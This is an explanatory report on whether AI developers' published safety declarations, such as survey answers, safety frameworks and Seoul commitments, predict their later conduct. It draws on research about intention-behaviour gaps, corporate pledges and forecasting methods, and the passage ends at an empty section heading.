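# Do AI developers' declared safety practices predict what they do later?

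## What do AI developers declare, and what would it mean for a declaration to predict conduct?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly describe the tests they run on a model before release, how they protect staff who report a danger, and what they would do if a model became able to do serious harm. Many of these measures are voluntary, and outsiders can rarely watch a company carry them out, so governments and researchers often have little evidence beyond what the company says. A *declaration* is a developer's statement, in a survey or in public, of what it does or will do about safety. *Conduct* is what the developer did, as shown by evidence other than the declaration. Whether declarations predict conduct depends on how companies have behaved, what kind of statement they made, and what counts as a successful prediction.

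### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The main survey of developers' safety practices is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of the Index since 2024. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts read a file of evidence on the companies and gave them letter grades in six domains, which the institute divides into 37 indicators.

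Most of that evidence is public, consisting of policies, technical reports, research papers and news stories. The survey is meant to fill gaps in the public evidence. The institute sent it by e-mail on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The survey has 35 questions according to the institute's methodology chapter, but 34 according to the instructions on the form (16 on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on the use of new models inside the company, and 9 on safety frameworks, teams and other practices). Most are multiple choice with room for a comment, and a company may skip any of them.

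Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the previous edition. Companies that don't reply may differ from those that do, so the five can't be assumed to represent all nine.

The Future of Life Institute told the companies beforehand that it would publish every survey answer in full, and it did. This gives them a reason to be careful, since an employee who knows an answer is wrong can read it too. They also have a reason to make themselves look good, because the reviewers use the answers when they grade the companies. Nobody checks the claims independently. The institute says it must assume official reports are truthful, and it calls this a significant limitation. A survey answer is therefore a declaration and cannot serve as evidence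 of conduct, even when it describes something the company says it has already done.

The form's section on outside testing covers each company's most capable public model. The printed list gives GPT-5 as OpenAI's model, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5. To check whether a practice carried over to the next model, a reader first has to establish which model the answer described.

### Where else developers make declarations

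Developers make many of their promises in *safety frameworks*, published policies that set out which model capabilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do about them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They found the commitments so vague that it is "difficult to predict company decisions" from them, or to determine afterwards whether a company kept its word.

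AI developers also make promises to governments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework if it had not yet done so, to state there which risks it would deem intolerable, and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk down. More companies joined later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories.

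The G7 group of large economies also runs a voluntary reporting framework under its Hiroshima AI Process. Developers report how they govern their systems and manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, published a comparison of these reports in September 2025.

### Four kinds of declaration

These channels mix kinds of statements that a forecaster should keep apart. The 2026 survey has at least one question for each of four kinds, with the wording condensed below.

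| Kind | Question in the 2026 survey | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | What level of safety testing does the company require before broad internal use of a frontier model? | Internal records from the same date |
| Plan | Which parts of the safety framework has the company not yet put in place, and when does it expect to do so? | Whether the missing part exists by the stated date |
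| Conditional commitment | Does a written policy require the company to notify outside authorities if testing shows that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold? | What the company does once a model exceeds the threshold |
| Agreement with a principle | Does the company agree that AI models should reason in ways that humans can follow? | Nothing definite |

Only plans and conditional commitments are intentions, because they name something the developer has yet to do. A plan with a date comes due on that date, but a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act only if something happens, may never come due. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set the thresholds that trigger action, with input from governments "as appropriate". If a developer sets a threshold so high that no model reaches it, or never concludes that a model has crossed it, no one can check whether the developer would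 have kept its promise.

Each answer has to be classified separately, because a single question can elicit more than one kind of declaration. In the question about safeguards on internal use, most of the options describe current practices, such as keeping logs for at least 30 days. But one option is a conditional commitment, for a company that does not yet keep logs but has a written plan to start once its models reach a specified level of capability.

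Much of the form covers written policies, which raise the same difficulty. One question in the whistleblowing section is whether the company promises to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. Anyone with the document can check that such a policy exists now, but the promise is a conditional commitment, which can be tested only when someone makes a real report.

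A statement of present practice contains no promise, yet people use it as a forecast all the time. They read that a company tests its models in some way and suppose that it will test the next one likewise. The inference needs the statement to be true and the practice to last. Let *q* be the chance that the statement is true today, *s* the chance that a practice which exists today will still exist on the date of the forecast, and *a* the chance that a developer without the practice will have adopted it by then. The chance of finding the practice on that date is

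*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *a*.

In an invented example where *q* is 90%, *s* is 80% and *a* is 20%, the chance is 74%. If *q* is only 60%, because the company's word is doubtful, the chance falls to 56%. If *q* stays at 90% but *s* is 50%, it falls to 47%. So a fairly trustworthy answer about a short-lived practice can be a worse guide to the future than a doubtful answer about a durable one. Checking whether companies tell the truth today addresses only *q*.

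Agreement with a principle is the weakest kind of declaration to test against later conduct. The survey's principles begin with "Leading AI companies should", and a company can sincerely agree with one without saying what it will do or when. Companies that agree may later behave differently from those that don't, and that correlation would be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't show that a company had kept or broken its agreement.

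### Three ways for words and deeds to part

A developer might announce in January that outside experts get two weeks to test each of its models before release, and that from July they will get four.

Suppose the access logs show that the experts were getting nine days in January. The missing five days are a *reporting gap*, the difference between a developer's stated current practice and its actual practice. This gap already existed on the day of the announcement, so an auditor with the logs could have found it that day.

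In September the developer releases a new model after giving the experts two weeks instead of the four it had promised. This shortfall is a *follow-through gap*, the difference between what a developer said it would do and what it later did. No auditor could have found the gap in January, when the developer may have fully intended to keep its promise.

The developer might instead rewrite its policy in June, before the longer period begins, to read "up to four weeks". This is a *revision*, meaning a change to a commitment, announced or not, made before the commitment is tested. If the experts again get two weeks in September, there is no gap against the June wording but still a two-week gap against the January wording. Both measurements are correct, so a forecaster has to write down in January which text will count. Revisions can tighten a promise as well as loosen it, and some follow from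 better knowledge. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

Outside testing can also get longer even when a developer breaks its promise. If the experts really had nine days in January and fourteen in September, their testing time grew by more than half, but the developer still didn't do what it said it would. Predicting whether testing will get longer is therefore different from predicting whether the company will keep its promise.

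### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

To judge how much to believe the January announcement, a forecaster usually starts with what happened to similar promises. Suppose 50 companies in some industry promised a safety measure by a fixed date, and 30 delivered it on time. The 50 promises are the *reference class*, the past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. The *base rate*, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, is 60%.

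Choosing the reference class takes judgement, and the answer can depend on it. A narrower class contains cases more like the new one, but fewer of them. Promises by all large companies would supply many cases, but most would have little to do with AI. Promises by AI developers are much more similar to the new case, but there are few of them. This developer might have made only one dated promise about outside testing, or none.

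*Calibration* means adjusting stated intentions or probabilities to match the frequencies in past records. A company that says "we will" in effect announces a probability of 100%. If past records show that companies kept 60% of such promises, the calibrated reading of "we will" is 60%. "We aim to" might call for a lower figure if companies that used those words delivered less often. A forecaster's own probabilities can be tested the same way. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events given a 70% probability happen.

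A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which companies will do better than others. For example, a forecaster who gives every company the base rate, whatever it has declared, is well calibrated as long as the base rate holds.

### What "predict" can mean

A declaration could predict conduct in any of three senses. It might rank developers correctly, so that those that declare a practice are more likely to follow it than those that do not. It might give the correct probability that a developer will follow the practice. Or it might improve on the forecast someone would have made without it. People confuse these senses, but a set of declarations can meet one and fall far short of another.

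An invented example with 20 developers shows the difference. Ten declare they will adopt a safety measure within a year, and four of them do. The other ten declare nothing, and one of them adopts the measure anyway.

The declarations do fairly well at ranking developers by whether they later acted. Developers that made a declaration were four times as likely to act as those that did not. Five developers acted and fifteen did not, which gives 75 pairs of one that acted and one that did not. The declarations rank 36 of these pairs correctly and 6 wrongly. The other 33 are ties, because either both developers made a declaration or neither did.

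As probabilities they are poor. A reader who takes them at face value expects all ten promises to come true and gets four.

For the third sense one needs a way to score forecasts. A common one is the Brier score: take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all cases, so that lower is better. The reader who takes every declaration at face value, and every silence as a no, scores 0.35. Someone who ignores the declarations and gives all 20 developers the base rate of 25% scores 0.19. The trusting reader would have done better not to look. But a third person, who gives 40% to developers that made the declaration and 10% to the rest, scores 0.165 and beats them both. (This person has it easy, since the 40% and 10% come from the very cases on which the score rests. A real forecaster has to take them from earlier cases,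 which may be few or different.)

Companies' declarations may still help predict their conduct even if the companies often fail to do what they say. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on the contrast between reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is a fair warning against taking declarations at face value, but it covers only three companies and doesn't estimate how often companies break their commitments. It also doesn't show whether declarations, adjusted for companies' tendency to fall short, would predict conduct better than a forecast that ignored them.

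The third sense matters most to someone deciding how much weight to give a company's word, but its standard changes with what a forecaster already knows. Even without the declaration, a forecaster can consider the developer's record, its commercial position and what the law demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the White House's SI ("Super Intelligence") Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company's promise of an outside audit gave a forecaster some new information if it was made before that deadline was set, but it adds much less if made afterwards, even if the company keeps it to the letter.

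## How well do stated intentions predict behaviour where there are many records?

Few of AI developers' promises have come due, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to look at other people's promises too. Psychologists, market researchers and political scientists have spent decades comparing what people say they will do with what they do. Other companies are a closer comparison to AI developers, but there is less research on them. One study does follow more than a thousand firms with targets due in the same year.

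### What people intend and what they do

Psychologists usually measure an intention by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I intend to do X", then checking later who did X (Prestwich, *Implementation intentions*, 2015). Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) pooled ten earlier meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of other studies), which covered 422 studies. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that intention accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour, which is 0.53 squared (McDermott, 2016). If half the people in a study intended to exercise, and half of all the people in it ended up exercising, a correlation of that size would mean that about 77% of those who intended to exercise did so, along with about 23% of the rest.

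Rhodes and de Bruijn, in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, combined studies of whether people were as active as public health guidelines recommend. They found a 48% gap between intention and behaviour, mostly because people who meant to be active weren't.

A correlation can't show that the intention caused the behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines 47 experimental tests in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with a control group's. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, which puts the average treated person ahead of about 75% of the control group. Behaviour rose by only 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the average treated person ahead of about 64%.

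This link looks much weaker than Sheeran's. A difference of 0.36 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18 between getting the treatment and acting, which accounts for 3% of the variation in behaviour instead of 28%. One reason is that a simple correlation also reflects other things that affect both intention and behaviour. Someone who already runs three times a week, or who has free evenings and a park nearby, will probably both intend to run next week and do it. Random assignment spreads such people evenly over both groups, so their habits and circumstances can't produce the difference between the groups.

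But the drop from 28% to 3% exaggerates how much weaker the link is, because part of the drop comes from how the link was measured. The treatments moved intentions by only two-thirds of a standard deviation, and people within each group still differed a good deal from one another, so receiving the treatment was bound to correlate weakly with behaviour. Dividing 0.36 by 0.66 gives a change in behaviour of about 0.55 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intention, almost exactly what Sheeran's 0.53 would predict. This is a rough check, and it may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment that changes what people intend might also teach them skills or give them confidence.

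A declaration can help a forecaster predict what a developer will do even if it has no effect on the developer. A government that presses a reluctant developer to sign a commitment has more need to know whether signing changes behaviour. If the developers that sign willingly are the careful ones, persuading a careless one to sign won't make it behave like them.

Past behaviour and stated intentions can both help predict what people will do, and Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, worked out when each matters. People repeat a well-practised act in a stable setting largely from habit, so how often they did it before predicts whether they will do it again. When the act is unfamiliar, or the setting is unstable or difficult, they have to decide what to do, and their intentions guide them. By analogy, a test that a developer runs on every new model is close to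 a habit. Withholding a finished model because it crossed a danger threshold would be a hard and unfamiliar decision, and a forecaster would have little past behaviour to go on.

### Shoppers and voters

Market researchers routinely ask consumers what they plan to buy. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, Morwitz's review of sixty years of this work, concludes that purchase intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar pointed out in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* that earlier studies had looked only at how accurate intentions were on their own. No one had shown that a forecast based on intentions could improve on extending the past trend in sales. If a shop has sold about a thousand kettles a month all year, asking customers what they plan to buy is unlikely to improve on a forecast of a thousand for next month.

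Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (1997), asked what makes forecasts based on stated intentions more or less accurate, in order to advise managers. Voting is a good place to study this question because public records in the United States show who voted.

*Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched 29,403 interviews from seven pre-election surveys with those records. Five of the surveys were about the 2008 presidential election, one was about the 2009 election in New Jersey, and one was about the 2011 recall elections for the Wisconsin state senate. Of the people who said in 2008 that they were "almost certain" to vote, 13% did not. Neither did 54% of those who said yes in New Jersey, or 17% of those who said "definitely" in Wisconsin.

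People who said they would not vote were also often wrong. More than half of the 201 who said so in 2008 voted, as did 29% in New Jersey and 40% in Wisconsin. Rogers and Aida suggest that some may have said no to get off the phone or to express disgust with politics, and that campaigns or friends may have persuaded others later. A developer that declares nothing may likewise adopt a safety measure because a customer or a new law requires it, so a forecaster shouldn't treat silence as a refusal.

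The New Jersey callers phoned only Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. These occasional voters were much less likely to follow through than the regular voters in the other surveys. The result is surprising because the conditions seem ideal for a good forecast. The callers asked a yes-or-no question about a single act on a fixed day less than a week away.

The table uses Rogers and Aida's figures to show the share of people who voted, grouped by whether they had said they would vote and whether they had voted in two earlier elections. The earlier elections were the previous two general elections for 2008 and 2009, and two elections with similar turnout for Wisconsin.

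| Election and answer | Had voted in neither | Had voted in both |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential: almost certain to vote | 64.8% | 93.5% |
| 2008 presidential: will not vote | 31.5% | 75.7% |
| 2009 New Jersey: yes | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| 2009 New Jersey: no | 24.2% | 66.4% |
| 2011 Wisconsin: definitely | 56.3% | 91.6% |
| 2011 Wisconsin: will not vote | 16.0% | 81.8% |

In all three elections, people who had voted in both earlier elections but said they would not vote turned out more often than people who had voted in neither but said they would. Only 70 to 122 people in each election were in the first group, so that group's turnout rates are rough. In models that also included age and gender, past voting predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts did. For 2008, the models explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout with forecasts alone, 10.8% with past voting alone, and 12.3%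 with both. In Wisconsin the figures were 13.6%, 18.1% and 22.1%.

People's answers still helped predict whether they would vote. In every group with the same voting record, those who said they would vote did so more often than those who said they wouldn't. The difference was largest among people who had voted in neither earlier election. In Wisconsin, it was 40 percentage points for them and 10 for people who had voted in both. This offers slight support for using a developer's stated intentions to predict its behaviour when it has no long record of keeping promises. But most people who had voted in neither election had passed up two chances to vote, whereas a developer may not yet have had a chance to keep or break its commitments.

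Reminding people of their voting record didn't make their predictions more accurate. In Wisconsin, Rogers and Aida asked one group to recall whether they had voted in an earlier election before predicting whether they would vote in the next, and asked another group to predict first. About 80% of each group predicted correctly. Most people could recall correctly whether they had voted, so forgetting doesn't explain the wrong predictions. Someone forecasting from a declaration has to consider the record separately, because whoever made the declaration may not have taken it into account.

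An outsider's judgement can also add to what people say about themselves. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers describes a study of 4,463 people in which most of those who said they would vote did not. Those whom the callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely. A second study of 3,064 people repeated the finding and traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception, most of which are missing from a written survey answer.

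### Corporate climate targets due in 2020

Companies have set thousands of targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions, many with a stated amount and deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020, using data from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which collects companies' reports on their emissions and targets. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

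By the firms' own reports, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before disclosing the outcome. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) uses Finnair, Finland's national airline, as its example. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

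The base rate depends on how we count the 320 firms that did not report an outcome. Without them, 633 of 721 firms (88%) met their targets, but the rate falls to 61% if all 320 count as failures. Jiang and colleagues could use disclosed emissions to check those of the 320 with absolute targets, which limit total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output. They found that 63% of these firms would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320, about 118 would have met their targets without reporting it, and the overall rate would be about 72%.

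A forecaster who looks only at promises that companies still talk about would therefore greatly overestimate how often companies keep their promises. Firms that dropped their targets were more likely to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years, although some replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Only 15% of the dropped targets were dropped in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of these cases.

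Even the 61% may be too high. Jiang and colleagues counted a firm as having met its targets if it met one and dropped another, and they excluded firms that stopped reporting to CDP. The firms with 2020 targets also had better environmental performance than other firms reporting to CDP. Apart from the checks on emissions, the study relied on firms' own accounts of their progress.

Companies faced few consequences for missing a target. Of the 88 that failed, only 26 acknowledged it in their sustainability reports, and the media covered three, all of which had admitted the failure themselves. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, all to announce successes. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment or shareholder proposals after a failure, and none overall in environmental ratings. Yet announcing a target had improved both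 a company's media coverage and its ratings. This gives companies a reason to announce targets they don't expect to meet.

### Responsible Care, an industry code without penalties

Chemical companies made a broader promise in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed Americans losing confidence in the industry. The industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members committed to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, and each year they assessed their own progress in a report signed by the chief executive. The programme didn't require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for not meeting its requirements.

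King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms. They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They then compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

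The comparison showed no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. It accounted for each firm's size, visibility, initial emissions and focus on chemicals, so the result doesn't simply reflect differences in the kinds of firm that joined.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known firms. King and Lenox had predicted this, partly because dirtier firms have more to gain from looking like everyone else. The firms with 2020 climate targets, by contrast, were cleaner than others reporting to CDP. A declaration alone can therefore be a sign of either better or worse performance, depending on who stands to gain from making one.

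The industry as a whole did get cleaner. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In response to the study, the industry said it had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Those changes came after the years King and Lenox studied, so they do not rebut the finding, but the finding also cannot be used to judge the later programme.

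### The Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable is an association of chief executives of the largest US companies. In August 2019, 181 of them released a new "Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation", according to WRI's *Are 200 CEOs Stuck in Yesterday’s Corporate Sustainability?* (2019). It said that a company should deliver value to everyone with a stake in it, including workers and communities, not just shareholders. Whether the signatories did what it said is still disputed.

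In *Is There Real Virtue Behind the Business Roundtable's Signaling?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2019) compared listed companies whose chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's statement with others in the same industries, matched for size and financial performance. They reported that the signatories had committed more violations of federal rules in data beginning in 2014. In a later version of the research, *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2023), they again found no evidence that signatories followed the approach the statement proclaimed.

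Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable view using a different measure, ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Signatories already scored higher than other companies in areas including their treatment of employees and communities. Signing was also associated with further improvement in later years, especially in those two areas.

Both sides could be right about their own measures. The 2019 comparison of violations mostly covers the years before the statement, so it can help show whether the signatories' good opinion of themselves was deserved, but not whether signing changed anything. The ESG scores also cover years after the signing, but a rating may partly reflect what a company says. Jiang and colleagues found that companies' environmental ratings rose when they announced climate targets and generally didn't fall when they missed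 them. Even if signatories improved more, this could be because companies already planning improvements were more willing to sign.

Part of the disagreement is about what the companies promised. Fortune (2021) reported on researchers who looked for changes in the signatories' bylaws, governance guidelines and policies and argued that the statement had little substance. The Business Roundtable answered that the statement never required such changes. A forecaster can't settle this by collecting more data, because the two sides disagree about what would count as keeping the promise. Many of AI developers' statements of principle also leave unclear what would count as keeping them.

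### What goes with following through

These records contain clues about which promises people and companies keep, though most of the evidence is correlational, and some is surprisingly weak.

A good record is the best-supported sign that people or companies will do what they say. In all three elections that Rogers and Aida studied, people's past voting predicted whether they would vote better than their own predictions did. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with a history of breaking rules were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate. Short and Toffel see this as a serious limit on using self-regulation to reform struggling organisations, since the companies that most need it are the least likely to carry it out.

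Monitoring helps too, but it can backfire. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied firms in China that held certificates under international management standards. The firms' compliance depended on their own capabilities, the penalties they expected, what their customers wanted and how closely those customers monitored them. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose emissions received more media coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them.

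In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, however, only 57% of the firms met their climate targets, compared with 71% elsewhere. The difference came mainly from targets that disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under scrutiny may drop targets to avoid being seen missing them, or that companies elsewhere may claim successes they didn't achieve. If the first explanation is right, someone monitoring AI developers needs to keep a copy of every commitment, including any that the developer later removes from its website.

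The effect of penalties is harder to isolate. Responsible Care had almost none and produced no detectable benefit, but King and Lenox had no version of the programme with penalties to compare it with. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's association, which twice passed its own assessments to the government regulator. The regulator then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. Short and Toffel likewise argue that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace state enforcement.

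People's control over the outcome should also matter. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues explain that the theory of planned behaviour, a standard account of how intentions lead to action, predicts that people are more likely to act on an intention when they feel in control. The climate targets fit this pattern. In low-emission industries 70% of firms met them, compared with 56% in high-emission industries, where cuts may be harder to make. FedEx, one of the companies that admitted missing its target, cited the short supply of sustainable aviation fuel. But Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the firm missed it, so we can't judge difficulty from the size of the promised cut alone. An AI developer has much more control over how many days it gives outside testers than over whether it can make a dangerous model safe.

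Specific wording may help people check a promise more than it helps ensure that the promise is kept. The Responsible Care code on pollution called for ongoing reductions without specifying their size. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices, which makes such a promise almost impossible to break. The climate targets had numbers and dates, so researchers could count the failures. But the New Jersey voters were also asked a specific question, and most of those who said yes did not vote.

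A promise with a short deadline may be more likely to be kept because there is less time in which to abandon it. If, for illustration, companies abandoned 5% of their remaining commitments each year, 95% would survive one year but only about 60% would survive ten. Most of the climate targets that disappeared did so before their final year. However, none of these studies compared otherwise similar promises with short and long deadlines, and the New Jersey survey shows that even a deadline a few days away doesn't guarantee follow-through.

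### Can a company have an intention?

A voter who says she will vote also decides on the day whether to go. In a company, a policy team may write the declaration, while engineers run the tests and a product manager sets the release date. The company can therefore break its promise without anyone having lied or changed their mind. One might object that research on people's intentions has no bearing on companies.

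The objection does rule out using numbers from psychology, such as Sheeran's 0.53, to estimate how strongly a company's statements should correlate with its conduct. But a forecast based on company records doesn't depend on companies having intentions. Of the 1,041 firms with climate targets, 61% reported meeting them, which is evidence of what companies do after making such promises.

If a simple version of the objection were right, we would also expect better results when the people in charge make the promise themselves. In Responsible Care, chief executives signed the annual self-assessments, and King and Lenox still found no benefit. Chief executives also signed the Business Roundtable statement, and its results are disputed. Neither case is a clean test, because there is no matching set of promises from junior staff, but a chief executive's signature clearly isn't enough to ensure good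 results. It may change little for the people who do the work. The Business Roundtable said outright that its statement required no change to companies' governance guidelines.

Some broken promises are deliberate rather than the result of poor communication between departments. Christmann and Taylor describe firms that chose how far to comply based on what their customers could see and punish. In that respect, a company can behave much like a single decision-maker, and an outsider can partly predict its conduct from its incentives.

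A promise is more credible if it has already changed the work of the people who must carry it out, for example through a budget, a named person in charge, or the authority to delay a release. If a developer promises outside experts four weeks for testing, a forecaster can look for those four weeks in the schedule for the developer's next model.

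## How is a stated intention turned into a forecast?

"We will" doesn't mean a 100% chance, so a forecaster has to estimate the probability, using a method that depends on the records available. Yes-or-no answers alone give only a wide range, but a forecaster with thousands of past cases can estimate a separate probability for each respondent.

### What yes-or-no answers reveal by themselves

In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) worked out what a forecaster can learn from stated intentions with no past record. He assumed that respondents are honest and as well informed as they can be. Each respondent knows her own chance of acting, given what she knows on the day of the survey, but later events will determine whether she acts. The survey accepts only yes or no, so she says yes if her chance is above 50% and no if it is below.

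The people who say yes must then have an average chance of acting between 50% and 100%, and the people who say no must have one between 0% and 50%. Let *Y* be the share who say yes. The expected share who act is lowest if every yes means 50% and every no means 0%. It is highest if every yes means 100% and every no means 50%. So the limits are:

lowest = 0.5 × *Y*

highest = *Y* + 0.5 × (1 − *Y*)

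If four people out of five say yes, *Y* is 0.8, and the expected share who act lies between 40% and 90%. The range is always 50 percentage points wide, and surveying more people doesn't narrow it.

In an example from Manski, everyone in a group has a 51% chance of acting. When asked whether they will act, they all say yes because that is slightly more likely than not, and about half of them do. The other half turn out to be wrong, even though they answered honestly and gave the best answer they could. A large gap between what people say and what they do is therefore not enough to show that they were careless or dishonest.

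The limits apply to the expected share, and the actual share can fall outside them. If the four who said yes each had a 50% chance of acting and the fifth had no chance, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that nobody acts, even if their outcomes were independent. Shared events make such surprises much more likely. Manski points out that if a single event decides the matter for everyone, either all act or none do. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI developers, because one new law or one rival's release could change several companies' plans at once.

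Manski tested the limits on a survey of Americans from the high-school class of 1972, who said in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing the following October. Among the men, 80% of those who expected to be working were working, and so were 42% of those who didn't expect to be. Both figures fit the limits. But only 16% of the men who expected to be taking vocational courses were taking them, when honest and well-informed answers should have given at least 50%. In a 1970 national fertility survey, 66% of the women who intended to have more children did so within five years, which also fits. Of those who intended to have their next child within two years, only 41% did, which is again below the 50% minimum. Manski called the evidence mixed and declined to guess at the reasons for the failures.

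The 50% cut-off is also an assumption. If respondents said yes only when their chance was above 80%, four yeses out of five would imply an expected share between 64% and 96%. The range is narrower, but the forecaster would learn less from a no, since it could come from someone with a 75% chance. A company that publishes its answers might set the cut-off high, for fear of embarrassment, or low, to look good, and the forecaster can't tell which from the answers.

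The wording of the question matters too. Manski distinguishes asking people what they expect to do from asking what they would choose if they had to decide now. Asked to decide now, a developer might sincerely say that it would delay a release over a worrying test result, yet expect competition to change its mind later. For forecasting, Manski prefers asking people what they expect to do, because the forecaster can use the answer without knowing how the respondent makes decisions.

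### Asking for a probability

The simplest way to narrow Manski's range is to let people give their chance as a number. The economist F. Thomas Juster thought that statements about buying intentions were implicit probability statements, so he asked for the probabilities directly. His eleven-point scale, as printed in Befurt and Silk (2019), runs from 0, "No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)", through 5, "Fairly good possibility (5 in 10)", to 10, "Certain, practically certain (99 in 100)".

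The forecast is the average of the answers:

expected share who act = sum of the stated probabilities ÷ number of people

Suppose a survey asks ten people whether they will buy a car this year, and only one says yes. They then rate their chance of buying on Juster's scale. The person who said yes chooses 8 in 10. Of the other nine, four choose 2 in 10, two choose 1 in 10, and three choose the lowest point, 1 in 100. The probabilities add up to 1.83 expected purchases, so the forecast is that about 18% will buy. Counting only the yeses would give 10%, because it leaves out the people who said no, who account for more than half of the expected purchases.

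This is close to what happened in an experiment that Juster ran with the US Bureau of the Census in 1963 and 1964 and reported in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966). The same households answered both kinds of question and later said what they had bought. People who didn't intend to buy accounted for most purchases, and the probability scale distinguished the likelier buyers among them. Another 10% of the sample answered "don't know" to the intentions question, but all of them gave a probability. Stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying as stated intentions did, and intentions added no information once Juster knew the probabilities.

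The average stated probability tended to be lower than the share of households that bought, especially for cars. The scale ranks people well, but a forecaster still needs some past outcomes to correct the average.

Few surveys asked for probabilities when Manski wrote, and he attributed this to a belief that people couldn't answer such questions sensibly. Manski (2004) reports that economists had been asking them since the early 1990s, and argues that the answers let researchers check assumptions about what people expect. A survey of AI developers could likewise ask how likely a company is to keep a safety promise. A company might hesitate to publish "6 in 10" next to its own promise, though, so private answers would probably be more useful than public ones.

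### Weights for each answer

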